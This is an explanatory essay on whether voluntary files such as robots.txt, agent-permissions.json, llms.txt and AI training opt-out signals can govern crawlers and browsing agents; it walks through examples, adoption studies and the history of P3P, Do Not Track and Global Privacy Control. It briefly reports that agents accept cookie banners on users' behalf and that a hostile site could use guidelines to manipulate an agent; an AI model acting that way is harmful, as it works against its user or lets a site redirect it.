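# Can voluntary machine-readable conventions govern autonomous AI agents?

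## How robots.txt works, and how an agent differs from a crawler

A robots.txt file is a plain text file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that automated visitors may and may not request. Owners have published such files since 1994, and in 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, issued the format as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The format is a convention because no technical mechanism forces machines to follow the rules, and the terms "allow" and "disallow" suggest more control than the file provides. Its designer had in mind crawlers, which are programs that collect pages in bulk on a schedule set by their operator, the company or person that runs them. AI systems now also click, type, submit forms and buy things for people, and several groups have proposed similar files to tell those systems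 what they may do. Understanding the limits of robots.txt makes it easier to judge how much these newer files could achieve.

### From a mailing list to RFC 9309

In 1993 and 1994, programs that follow links from page to page, then called "robots", were a nuisance to people who ran web servers. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists the complaints. Some robots swamped servers with rapid-fire requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others followed links into endless trees of generated pages, or triggered scripts "with side-effects (such as voting)". The original worries therefore included robots doing things on a site as well as reading it.

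Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British company Nexor, proposed a remedy in February 1994. His message to the www-talk mailing list, *Important* (Koster, 1994), described it as only a "partial solution", but one that required no change to servers, browsers or protocols. The robots mailing list reached a consensus on the text on 30 June. Three days later, Koster reported in *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994) that most robots in operation already used the method or would soon. The community was small enough that Koster kept a list of all known robots, and The Web Robots Pages' *The Web Robots FAQ* advised site owners to trace a misbehaving robot and email the person responsible. The consensus text describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody".

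Koster's *A Method for Web Robots Control* (1996) set out a stricter specification for robots.txt as an IETF draft, which expired. His *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (1996) argued that any future version should be either an RFC, the IETF's form of publication, or a standard backed by the World Wide Web Consortium. That did not happen for more than two decades. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) justified a new attempt on the grounds that, without an official standard, developers had interpreted the protocol somewhat differently over the years. According to Rijo's *Explaining robots.txt* (2026), Google worked with Koster on the new draft, and RFC 9309 was published in September 2022 with Koster and three Google employees as authors.

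### Reading a file line by line

Suppose that an online shop at shop.example publishes this file at shop.example/robots.txt:

```
# robots.txt for shop.example
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Disallow: /account/
Allow: /account/help/
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /reviews/
```

Each line such as "Disallow: /checkout/" is a signal, one machine-readable statement of the site owner's wishes. The file has two groups, and a visiting program must first work out which one applies to it. Web requests normally carry a user-agent string, the name a program gives itself. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) requires a crawler to have a short name of this kind, made up of letters, hyphens and underscores, and to look for the group with that name, ignoring capitalization. A crawler called ExampleBot therefore obeys only the second group. It must keep out of the reviews, but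 it may request the checkout pages, because the group marked with an asterisk applies only to programs that have no group of their own. If an owner adds a group for one crawler and forgets to copy the general rules into it, that crawler may request everything the new group doesn't disallow.

A second crawler, LampFinder, follows the asterisk group because the file does not mention it by name. If there were no such group, no rules would apply to it. Before LampFinder requests a page, it compares the page's path with each rule from the first character onward, and the longest matching rule wins. For /account/help/returns, two rules match: "/account/", which is 9 characters long, and "/account/help/", which is 14. The second is an "allow", so LampFinder may fetch the page. For /account/orders, only the "disallow" matches, so LampFinder must not fetch it. If an "allow" and a "disallow" are equivalent,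 the crawler should follow the "allow". LampFinder may also fetch any path that no rule matches, such as /lamps/.

Koster's 1996 draft would instead have disallowed the help page, because it applied the first matching line, whatever its length, and "Disallow: /account/" comes first. So two programmers following different versions of the convention in good faith could have written crawlers that treated the same page differently.

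The "Crawl-delay" line asks for a pause between requests, here presumably ten seconds. It is not part of the standard, RFC 9309, which defines only "allow" and "disallow" as rules and lets crawlers interpret or ignore other lines. In his 1996 evaluation, Koster discussed a delay setting as one of several extensions that people had requested. The accepted practice then was to wait at least 30 seconds between requests. Support has stayed uneven. Rijo notes that Google ignores the line and that Bing has documented support for it since 2009.

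If robots.txt is missing, the server normally returns error 404, and any error in the 400 range means that the crawler may fetch whatever it likes. If the server itself fails and returns an error in the 500 range, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. If the failure lasts a long time, 30 days in the specification's example, the crawler may treat the file as absent or keep using an old copy. Error 403 means "forbidden", and Koster's 1996 draft recommended that a robot receiving it for robots.txt should treat the entire site as off limits. RFC 9309 instead treats it like a missing file. So if an owner blocks a crawler from everything, including robots.txt, and the block later fails, the crawler has no machine-readable refusal to obey.

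Crawlers may also cache the file, but they should not use the cached copy for more than 24 hours unless the server is unreachable. If a shop disallows a path in the file at noon, even crawlers that fully comply with the standard may therefore keep visiting that path until noon the next day.

The capitalised MUSTs in RFC 9309 define what a program has to do to conform to the protocol, and they don't bind every visitor. The introduction describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor", and adds, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Authorization would mean that the server checks something, such as a password, before it sends a page. With robots.txt alone, the server sends the page to anyone who asks, and only the visitor's own software checks the rules. The Web Robots Pages compare the file to a "No Entry" sign rather than a locked door. For real control, RFC 9309 refers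 owners to HTTP authentication, the web's built-in login mechanism. It also warns that listing a path makes it public, so an owner who writes "Disallow: /secret-sale/" reveals that path to anyone who reads the file.

### Crawler, fetcher and browsing agent

Suppose a person wants an AI assistant to buy a desk lamp from shop.example for less than forty dollars. Up to three kinds of program may visit the shop because of assistants like this one. A crawler may have collected the product pages weeks earlier for a search index or for training a model. When the person asks whether the lamp is in stock, a user-triggered fetcher retrieves the page so the assistant can answer. When the person says "buy it", a browsing agent opens the shop, puts the lamp in the cart, signs in, fills in the address and places the order.

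| | Who starts the request | What it can change on the site | Whose account it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | The operator, on its own schedule | Nothing by design, though its requests load the server | Normally none |
| User-triggered fetcher | A user, whose question calls for the page | Normally nothing | Normally none |
| Browsing agent | A user, who sets a task; the agent then chooses each step | Whatever a customer can change: carts, orders, forms, messages | Often the user's own |

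The companies' own labels only partly follow these distinctions. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for visits triggered by a user's question. Anthropic makes a similar split between ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, and uses a fourth name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers it hosts to complete tasks. Google has a single class of "user-triggered fetchers" that includes both a tool for retrieving news feeds and Google-Agent, which navigates sites and performs actions on request. That class combines the second and third rows of the table, although a program that can place an order poses quite different problems for a shop than one that reads a feed.

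Operators also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a visit that a user triggers, and the old texts don't settle the question. The Web Robots FAQ says an ordinary browser is not a robot because a human operates it and it does not automatically retrieve the documents a page links to. A fetcher that opens one page to answer a question meets the second condition, but it is less clear that it meets the first, since the person never handles the page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a study of AI search services, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) observe that such a program hands the page to software and not to the user, "which arguably brings it under robots.txt". They attribute the difficulty to the web's rules having developed around familiar clients, such as a browser that shows a page to one person or a crawler that gathers many pages for an index.

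A browsing agent is harder still to classify. A person gives it one instruction, and it decides which links to follow. Koster's 1996 draft counts a program as a robot if it retrieves documents recursively, even if it chooses them by some heuristic and spaces its requests over a long time. An agent that opens a list of lamps, follows four of the links and compares prices comes fairly close to meeting that definition. Yet it also acts for a particular person, much as a browser does. RFC 9309 addresses "automated clients" and gives search engines as its example, but doesn't mention users who delegate a task. The FAQ did have an entry for "intelligent agents", programs that help a person choose a product or fill in a form, but its remark that these had "generally little to do with networking" is no longer true.

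When the lamp-buying agent reads the shop's file, it finds no group of its own, so the asterisk group applies and the checkout is closed to it. The owner may have written that line years ago to keep shopping carts out of search results, and might be happy to sell a lamp to an agent. Or the owner may want no automated orders at all. The line would look the same in both cases, because robots.txt rules name paths, not actions. Koster's 1996 draft explicitly applied the rules to any HTTP method, so a closed path was closed both to reading a page and to submitting a form. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, object that reading a page "differs fundamentally" from clicking a purchase button. Their example is a travel site that would let an assistant check seats but not pay for a booking without a person's approval. Newer file formats try to express this distinction.

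Robots.txt also relies on visitors to identify themselves, and anyone can send a false user-agent string. Browsing agents can be hard to identify even when nobody is being deceptive. Some run in a browser on the operator's servers, others on the user's own computer. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* describes both arrangements: Claude Cowork's browser is part of the desktop app and is unavailable when the computer is off, while ChatGPT Work has a cloud-based one. An agent on a customer's computer may reach a shop's site from the customer's home connection, signed in to the customer's account, and look very much like the customer.

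### Who has a stake in the purchase

The 1994 arrangement had two main parties, the people who ran servers and the people who wrote robots. The lamp purchase has at least four. The site owner runs the shop and publishes the signal. The operator built the assistant and decides whether it reads the signal. The user wants a lamp and has probably never heard of robots.txt. Third parties take no part in the transaction, and they include the hosting company that carries the traffic, other shoppers who find the site slow or the lamp sold out, and strangers who receive messages that an agent sends through a site. Marro and colleagues point out that harm often comes from scale rather than intent, since one automated form submission may be fine but hundreds per second can overwhelm a server. Chen and colleagues make a related complaint about AI search, that operators' choices burden parties who have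 no say in them.

The user can also lose out without being asked or noticing. Before the agent reaches the lamp, it may have to answer a cookie banner. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of automated web visits, reports that earlier controlled experiments found agents frequently accept such banners on the user's behalf, which increases the cookies that outside companies set. A convention for agents therefore has to address more than a site's wish to keep machines out. The user's instruction may conflict with the site's signal, and the operator has to decide in advance which one the agent will follow.

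Whether a text file can govern an errand like this one depends on three questions. Does the agent act differently than it would have if the shop had published nothing? Can anyone check this, given that the shop sees only incoming requests and the user sees mostly what the agent reports? If the agent places the order even though the shop has closed its checkout to agents, who bears the loss, and whom can the shop hold responsible?

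## What the new files let a site say to an agent

The line that closes /checkout/ in the lamp shop's robots.txt can't allow agents to view a cart but forbid them to pay for what is in it. In January 2026 Marro and colleagues proposed agent-permissions.json, a permission manifest that can make this distinction because it states which actions, as well as which pages, are open to agents. Several other new formats cover what machines read, what operators later do with the text, or what they should pay for it. A shop could publish all of those without stating whether agents may use its buy button.

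### A manifest for clicks and forms

The manifest normally sits at /.well-known/agent-permissions.json. A page can override this default with an HTML link tag that points to a different manifest, so a shop could set stricter rules for its checkout than for its catalogue. The file is written in JSON, a common notation for structured data, which Marro and colleagues chose because almost any program can parse it.

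Their paper describes four top-level fields:

- "metadata" holds the version, the date and the author.
- "resource_rules" sets out what an agent may do with particular elements of a page, such as a button or a form.
- "action_guidelines" holds instructions in ordinary language about broader behavior.
- "api" points to any direct software interfaces that the site offers. The authors would rather have agents use those than click through pages, because they break less often and are easier to audit.

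The same people, organized as the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group (LAS-WG), keep the specification in a public code repository, LAS-WG's *agent-permissions.json*. That version has a required fifth field, "strict". Setting it to true forbids any action that no rule mentions, and setting it to false allows such actions. A manifest written from the paper alone would lack the field and fail validation, and an agent should then treat the file as absent and use its own default policies. The repository marks the standard as a work in progress and lists no releases.

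A resource rule combines a verb, a selector, a yes or no, and optional modifiers. The specification has fifteen verbs, including "read_content", "follow_link", "click_element" and "submit_form", plus a wildcard that stands for all of them. Selectors use CSS, the notation web designers use to select parts of a page for styling. For example, "button" matches every button, and "#buy" matches the one element whose identifier is "buy". Modifiers can limit how often an agent acts, at what hours, and how many actions it performs at once, or they can require a person to confirm.

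For shop.example, a small manifest might look like this:

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": true,
  "resource_rules": [
    {"verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true,
     "modifiers": {"rate_limit":
       {"max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600}}},
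    {"verb": "set_input_value", "selector": "#checkout input",
     "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "click_element", "selector": "button", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy", "allowed": true,
     "modifiers": {"human_in_the_loop": true}}
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {"directive": "MUST NOT",
     "description": "Buy items in order to resell them."}
  ]
}
```

Suppose the agent from the earlier example returns to buy the desk lamp. It fetches the manifest, checks that the file is valid and keeps a copy. It is allowed to read anything on the site. It follows links to the lamp category, four lamps, the cart and the checkout, which uses seven of the ten links it is allowed per hour. It presses "Add to cart" under the general rule for buttons and types the address into the checkout form. Both the general rule and the "#buy" rule match the buy button. When rules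 share a verb, the specification follows the priority order of CSS, in which an identifier outranks a general element name. The "#buy" rule therefore applies, and the agent has to ask its user before it places the order.

Even a file this short is easy to get wrong. No rule mentions "scroll_page", so "strict" forbids the agent to scroll, which the owner surely did not intend. Setting "strict" to false, as the specification's own sample does, would allow scrolling but create a bigger problem. The "submit_form" verb sends a form without a click on any button, so an agent could submit the checkout form without asking its user and still break no rule. A redesign can also silently remove the requirement for confirmation. If a developer renames the buy button, "#buy" matches nothing and the general rule for buttons applies instead. Marro and colleagues have built a tool that crawls a site and generates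 a manifest from plain-language policies, and they suggest that owners could run it automatically as the site changes.

The specification applies the limit of ten links an hour to each agent instance, so the agents of a thousand customers may follow ten thousand links an hour. This is a weakness, because the reason given for such limits was that harm often comes from scale. The shop's robots.txt also still blocks the agent from /checkout/, although the manifest allows it to buy, and the specification has no rule for which file prevails.

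### What the browser can enforce and what the model has to interpret

A browsing agent usually acts through a driver, a program such as Selenium or Playwright that carries out the language model's commands in a browser. Resource rules are enforceable because the driver can check each command against the manifest before carrying it out. If the model issues a command to click "#buy" and a rule forbids it, the driver doesn't pass the click to the page. The check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so the same rule on the same page always gives the same result. LAS-WG's reference code, the *Agent Permissions Python Library*, performs this check on planned interactions. The rules are enforced only if the operator installs such a check, and only for actions that go through the driver.

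Action guidelines work differently because many things a site owner cares about don't correspond to any element on the page. For example, a reseller buying forty lamps presses the same button as a customer buying one. The library therefore adds rules such as "MUST NOT buy items in order to resell them" to the model's prompt. RFC 9309 uses the same kind of capitalized words, but a model may misread them in a prompt or give them too little weight. Marro and colleagues accept that this method cannot guarantee compliance. The specification calls for agents to log a breach of a MUST NOT as an error, but some part of the agent first has to recognize the breach.

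The paper also advises developers to treat guidelines as untrusted input, since a hostile site could use them to manipulate an agent, yet the model is supposed to follow them. This conflict matters because the guidelines cover many of the harms that site owners and third parties worry about most. The paper's examples are unsolicited messages, automated bulk bookings and bots that don't identify themselves in their usernames. The manifest rules that a driver can enforce mostly cover narrower matters, such as which button an agent may press and how often.

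### Permission without enforcement

The manifest contains no penalties and no means of blocking anyone. Marro and colleagues defend this as a design choice, because strong enforcement needs infrastructure that small sites can't afford, and a format limited to permissions can stay stable while methods of detecting and blocking bots change. Each site can then add whatever enforcement it likes, and its firewall can check whether a visitor is following the published rules instead of trying to detect malice. Some rules can't be checked this way. For example, when an order arrives from the "#buy" button, the shop can't see whether a person confirmed it.

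Marro and colleagues contrast the manifest with blanket blocking, which many sites already practice. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) measured how common this blocking is among merchants by trying to open the home pages of 555 sites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 43% among the 35 travel sites, and travel booking is the case that Marro and colleagues use to show what a manifest could permit. These sites would have to let declared agents through before a manifest could help them.

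A convention of this kind also needs agents that read it. The authors argue that a few suppliers, the maintainers of browser drivers, agent frameworks and hosted agent platforms, could get most agents to do so. If their software checked manifests by default, a developer who wanted to ignore the rules would have to switch the check off, and a company that did so would risk damage to its reputation and possibly legal trouble. Some people running their own agents would do it anyway, but the authors doubt that large public services would.

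There is good evidence that defaults affect the people who publish signals this way. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. On web platforms that opted customers out of AI training by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. The result doesn't apply as neatly to operators, because a shop owner may never open the settings page, whereas a developer whose agent keeps failing at a popular shop has an obvious reason to look for the switch.

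The argument so far concerns software that, on public evidence, hardly anyone has adopted. No major operator appears to have promised to obey agent-permissions.json, and Lawenda's survey, which collected several of the other new files, did not cover it. The file also has competitors, including AgentManifest, an experimental individual draft in the IETF's archive that is likewise meant to tell agents what they can safely do on a site before they start guessing from its visual interface.

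Marro and colleagues concede that many sites have little reason to adopt the manifest. It suits shops, booking services, government portals and documentation libraries, which gain when an agent completes a task. A site that relies on advertising can lose revenue even when an agent follows every rule, and they suggest that such sites would do better with schemes that charge automated visitors. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that a large network now uses blocking instead. On new domains, it keeps bots it classifies as agents off pages that display ads, unless the owner changes the setting.

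### Formats for reading, later use and payment

The other formats are often mentioned together with the manifest, but they answer different questions.

| Format | What it governs | What the lamp shop could state with it |
|---|---|---|
| llms.txt | Reading | These pages describe our lamps best |
| ai.txt | Mainly later use; several versions exist | Index the reviews, but don't train on them |
| Content Signals | Later use | Search results yes, AI training no |
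| AIPREF | Later use | No AI training on the reviews |
| Really Simple Licensing | Payment | Training on the reviews requires a license |
| agent-permissions.json | Action | Ask your user before you place an order |

An llms.txt file is a short guide to a site, written in Markdown, a simple text format, with links to versions of key pages that a language model can read easily. It contains no prohibitions for an operator to obey. Common Crawl, which maintains a large public archive of web pages, says it "grants nothing and blocks nothing". Estimates of its adoption vary widely. Common Crawl's summary of earlier studies cites Sistrix, which put it below 0.005% of all websites, and Ahrefs, which found the file on 28% of 137,210 domains. A year-long count by Originality.ai, reported by PPC Land, found 36,120 files among more than 3 million sites in May 2026, or roughly 1%, up from 4,088 files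 eleven months earlier.

Estimates may differ partly because researchers count different things as a file. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* describes a July 2026 experiment that requested 6.56 million addresses where llms.txt or its longer companion, llms-full.txt, might be. About a fifth of the requests succeeded, but fewer than half of those returned text. The others returned web pages, copies of robots.txt and other things. A study that counted every successful reply would have reported more than double the real number.

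Whichever figure is right, few machines seem to read the files. Of those that Ahrefs found, 97% never received a request. Over two months, the logs that Semrush monitored for one site recorded no visit by Google-Extended, PerplexityBot, ClaudeBot or GPTBot. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google-Extended is a control name that site owners write in robots.txt and that it doesn't change what Google's crawler fetches, so its absence from the logs means little.

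More than one proposal uses the name ai.txt. Marro and colleagues discuss a version that attaches rules to paths or page elements for actions such as "Train", "Index" and "Summarize". This version can't restrict clicks or require a person's approval. The IETF draft *AI.TXT*, an individual submission, would combine usage preferences with licensing terms, required attribution and rules for particular agents. Only about 400 sites have an ai.txt file, going by Originality.ai's totals. *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, a survey of about 4 million domains by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, found that robots.txt still dominates and that the newer permission files appear mostly on technology sites. No major operator appears to have promised to follow any version of ai.txt.

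Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. A site adds a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to its robots.txt, and a third setting covers AI input, the content a model uses when it answers. A version submitted to the IETF, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), expired in April 2026, but the signal has still spread. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of 569 startup websites in October 2026, and in Lawenda's survey it accounted for 81% of Czech opt-outs from AI training and 75% of Slovak ones.

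Most of the Czech and Slovak lines come from Shoptet, a platform that hosts online shops. Around August 2026, it started writing the line into its customers' robots.txt files, with training disallowed unless the shop owner changes the setting. Without Shoptet's template, the share of Czech sites that opt out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". An operator that reads the line cannot tell whether a shopkeeper objects to AI training or has never thought about it. The survey is also biased toward undercounting opt-outs, because it drew its main lists from Common Crawl, where sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear. A random sample of registered Slovak domains had an opt-out rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list.

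Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers put licensing terms for AI training, including payment, into robots.txt. The nonprofit RSL Collective launched it in September 2025, with Yahoo and Medium among the participants. Lawenda did not count RSL terms among the opt-outs, and no major AI operator appears to have publicly agreed to honor them. A crawler can still take the page without paying, whereas Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl, which Marro and colleagues describe, is a technical barrier that withholds the page until a recognized crawler identifies itself and agrees to the price.

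### The one promise from major operators

The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) has spent nearly two years on a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use. In notes from a 2026 meeting, the IETF compares the work to robots.txt and rules out technical enforcement. The group has adopted two drafts. One defines the categories of use, and the other lets sites attach a preference to their content, for example with the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt. Both were due to become proposed standards in August 2026. The group's page, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, showed the attachment draft as expired that summer. The August version of Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) opens with a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS".

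*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by November the group had nearly settled on a definition of AI training and had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. Its members were still arguing about a broader category that covers what a model does with web content after training, such as consulting a page to answer a question.

On October 30, 2026, while those arguments continued, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a shortcut. His draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, borrows AIPREF's definition of training and expresses the preference as an ordinary robots.txt group. If the lamp shop wanted to keep its customers' reviews out of training data, it would write:

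```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /reviews/
```

The "User-agent" line names a purpose, not a crawler. Because this fits the existing grammar, Cooper notes, many existing crawlers could read it quickly, and site owners would no longer have to list every AI company's crawler by name. The drawback is that "Disallow" acquires a second meaning. Under Kelley's token, the crawler may still fetch the page, but the operator is supposed to leave it out of training. Eight days earlier, Southern (2026) had reported in *Google's Illyes* on a Google video explaining that robots.txt covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content.

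Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed the token on the day Kelley submitted it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honor it from February 1, 2027, and that Google intends to do so early that year. Anthropic has started building support but has given no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the step a "voluntary effort" and promises it "in the coming months". The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, which receives more than a thousand individual submissions a year. Cooper thinks the lack of standing may not matter, because support from the four largest search and AI providers could make the token a standard in practice.

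The promise helps the lamp shop only with training, although Rijo reports that Google will also use the token to keep a site's pages out of the web sources that Gemini cites in its answers. Cooper points out that the companies could have added a matching token for search but didn't. An assistant that opens the lamp's page to check the price falls, if anywhere, into the category that AIPREF's members still dispute. AIPREF's vocabulary has no category for placing an order.

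## When obeying pays: incentives and the record of earlier web signals

In October 2026 four large companies promised to honor the new training token, although nobody can force them to. A simple way to judge whether a company will keep such a promise is to compare what it gains by breaking the rule with what it risks. Let G be the operator's gain from ignoring a signal, p the chance that somebody detects this, and L the loss that follows detection. An operator that cares only about the result will obey when

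G < p × L

Suppose an operator gains G = 10 by ignoring a closed path and loses L = 100 if caught. If sites detect 20% of breaches, the expected loss is 20, so the operator does better to obey. If they detect only 5%, the expected loss is 5, so it does better to ignore the rule. The better choice changes at a detection rate of G/L, or 10%.

"Detection" has to mean that someone who can impose the loss notices the breach and traces it to the operator. A shop that finds a strange visit in its logs but can't tell who sent it hasn't detected the breach in this sense. Operators choose a policy for their software rather than deciding at each visit, so all three quantities should cover the same period, such as a year.

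The inequality leaves out goodwill and professional pride, which may have mattered a lot in 1994. But so few people wrote robots then that a careless author was easy to find and could lose the respect of colleagues, so the inequality also favored obedience. It is hard to say whether goodwill and pride mattered more than self-interest.

### Search engines and shopping agents

A search engine has little to gain from ignoring robots.txt. Many of the paths that site owners close lead to shopping carts, account pages or endless generated listings, which would be useless in an index. Owners can also detect violations, because the crawler returns to the same sites under the same name and text from a closed page may appear in search results. Owners who object can block the crawler, and an engine that many sites block has fewer pages to show its users.

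Marro and colleagues explain the success of robots.txt in much the same way. They argue that major search engines followed it because their interests were sufficiently aligned with those of publishers. Scrapers, which want as much data as possible regardless of what the site's owner thinks, often ignored it. In their view, a manifest can't align anyone's interests by itself, but it lets parties coordinate when their interests already align.

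The operator of the agent buying a desk lamp gains more from ignoring the signal. An agent that stops at a closed checkout has failed at its job, and if that happens often, the user may switch to a competitor's assistant. Detection is also less likely, because an agent on the user's own computer can look like the user's browser. The shop may hesitate to impose a loss by blocking the agent, since that could turn away a customer. If the illustrative gain rises to 20 and the chance of detection falls to 5%, the loss has to exceed 400 for obeying to be the operator's better choice.

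Marro and colleagues also see incentives to obey. An agent that follows a manifest runs less risk of blocks, rate limits and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles sites use to keep out bots), and its developer can advertise it as more reliable. They expect that once manifests are common, software that ignores them will become harder to use on valuable sites. This would increase L, but only if sites can tell obedient agents from disobedient ones. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that many merchants turn away agents that identify themselves, so an agent may currently be worse off for doing so.

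The training token raises a similar problem. A crawler's visit looks the same in a server log whether or not the operator later trains a model on the page, so site owners will rarely detect a breach. But an operator that has publicly promised to honor the token has more to lose if it is caught.

### Three signals that nobody had to obey

Web companies and standards bodies have tried several other machine-readable signals since robots.txt, and their history is a rough test of the inequality. Robots.txt sends a signal from a site to its visitors, whereas the best-known privacy signals go from a visitor's browser to the site.

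| Signal | What it communicates | Who has to cooperate | Legal duty to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | A site's data practices | Site owners, by describing them truthfully | None |
| Automated Content Access Protocol | A publisher's terms for using its content | Search engines | None |
| Do Not Track | A user's wish not to be tracked | Sites and advertising companies | In California, only to disclose the response |
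| Global Privacy Control | A user's refusal to have personal data sold or shared | Sites and advertising companies | Yes, in California and several other states |
| ads.txt | Which companies may sell a site's advertising space | Buyers of advertising | None |

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2002, was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. A site would describe its data collection in a machine-readable file, and the browser would compare that file with the user's settings and accept or reject cookies accordingly. Few sites took part. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues blame a complicated file format and limited, inconsistent browser support, and add that some users found the tools annoying (*Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, 2025). Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues put more weight on the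 lack of enforcement (*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

Sites had some incentive to publish P3P policies, but not to make them informative. According to *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022), browsers encouraged sites to publish policies, and sites realized that they could post a technically valid one with no actual content. A browser could check whether the file was well formed but not what the site did with the data, so posting an empty policy took almost no effort and carried little risk. Most browsers dropped P3P in the mid-2000s, although Microsoft supported it until 2015.

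The Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP) was closer to today's proposals for AI. Associations of newspaper, magazine and book publishers announced it at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2006 and released a first version in November 2007. It extended robots.txt so that publishers could attach detailed permissions to their content instead of a plain yes or no. Publishers hoped search engines would follow their terms automatically, without a person interpreting legal language.

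The major search engines declined to adopt ACAP. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said in March 2008 that it didn't fit how the company's systems worked, and Google, Yahoo and MSN reaffirmed their support for robots.txt. Exalead, a much smaller engine, was the only one to confirm that it would adopt ACAP. In 2011 the publishers handed the protocol to a body that sets technical standards for the news industry.

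The publishers behind ACAP had no practical way to impose a loss on Google for refusing it. They could already have blocked Google with robots.txt, but they would have given up the readers who found them through search. Google refused in public, so detection was easy, but even a p of 100% doesn't help if L is close to zero. Really Simple Licensing, which also comes from publishers, faces a similar obstacle until a major AI operator agrees to it. The training token starts from a better position because the companies that would have to obey it backed it.

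Do Not Track was proposed in 2009 and fixed P3P's most obvious fault, its complexity, by reducing the message to a single setting. When a user switched it on, the browser sent every site a request not to track that user. Every major browser adopted it, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, but sites and advertising companies mostly did not.

Do Not Track struggled partly because nobody settled what "tracking" meant. According to Zimmeck and colleagues, the standard left the definition to companies and regulators, and the advertising industry largely ignored the signal, citing the lack of consensus and of any legal mandate. Advertisers also objected when Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, arguing that it reflected Microsoft's preference and not the user's. An AI company could raise the same objection to the training opt-outs that Shoptet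 writes into its customers' robots.txt files.

California passed a law about Do Not Track in 2013, but it required sites only to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) found that only 8% of the website privacy policies it examined contained the phrase "do not track", and 23% of the policies that mentioned the signal clearly committed to honoring it. These figures suggest that fewer than 2% of all the policies made the commitment. Such promises are also difficult to audit, according to the study, because users can see that a tracking company's code has loaded in their browser, but not what the company does with the data afterwards.

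A site that ignored Do Not Track kept its revenue from targeted advertising and faced a small chance of detection and almost no penalty. A Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn over the signal, but Zimmeck and colleagues regard the decision as isolated. Browser makers have since been removing the setting, and Mozilla refers Firefox users to Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track.

### Global Privacy Control and the price of ignoring it

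Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request and lets scripts on the page read the setting. The big difference is that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) requires a covered business that receives the signal to stop selling or sharing that person's data. The Act also supplies the definitions that Do Not Track lacked. A "sale", for instance, includes handing over data for "other valuable consideration" as well as for money.

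Zimmeck and colleagues date the obligation in California to January 2021. Colorado followed in July 2024, Connecticut and New Jersey in 2025, and Oregon in January 2026. The California Act covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, and it lets a site keep passing data to "service providers" whose contracts bar them from using it for their own purposes.

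The first large test was the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which agreed in August 2022 to pay $1.2 million. According to the law firm Lowenstein (2026), Sephora had not disclosed that it sold personal data, had not processed opt-outs sent through GPC, and had not fixed these problems within the 30 days it was allowed. The California Attorney General reached seven settlements under the Act up to February 2026. In Lowenstein's reading, the early ones mainly concerned whether a site had an opt-out mechanism at all, and the later ones whether the mechanism worked throughout the company's systems. Disney, for example, paid $2.75 million; Mondaq reports that the company had honored the signal only on the device that sent it, even when the user was signed in to an account that covered several devices.

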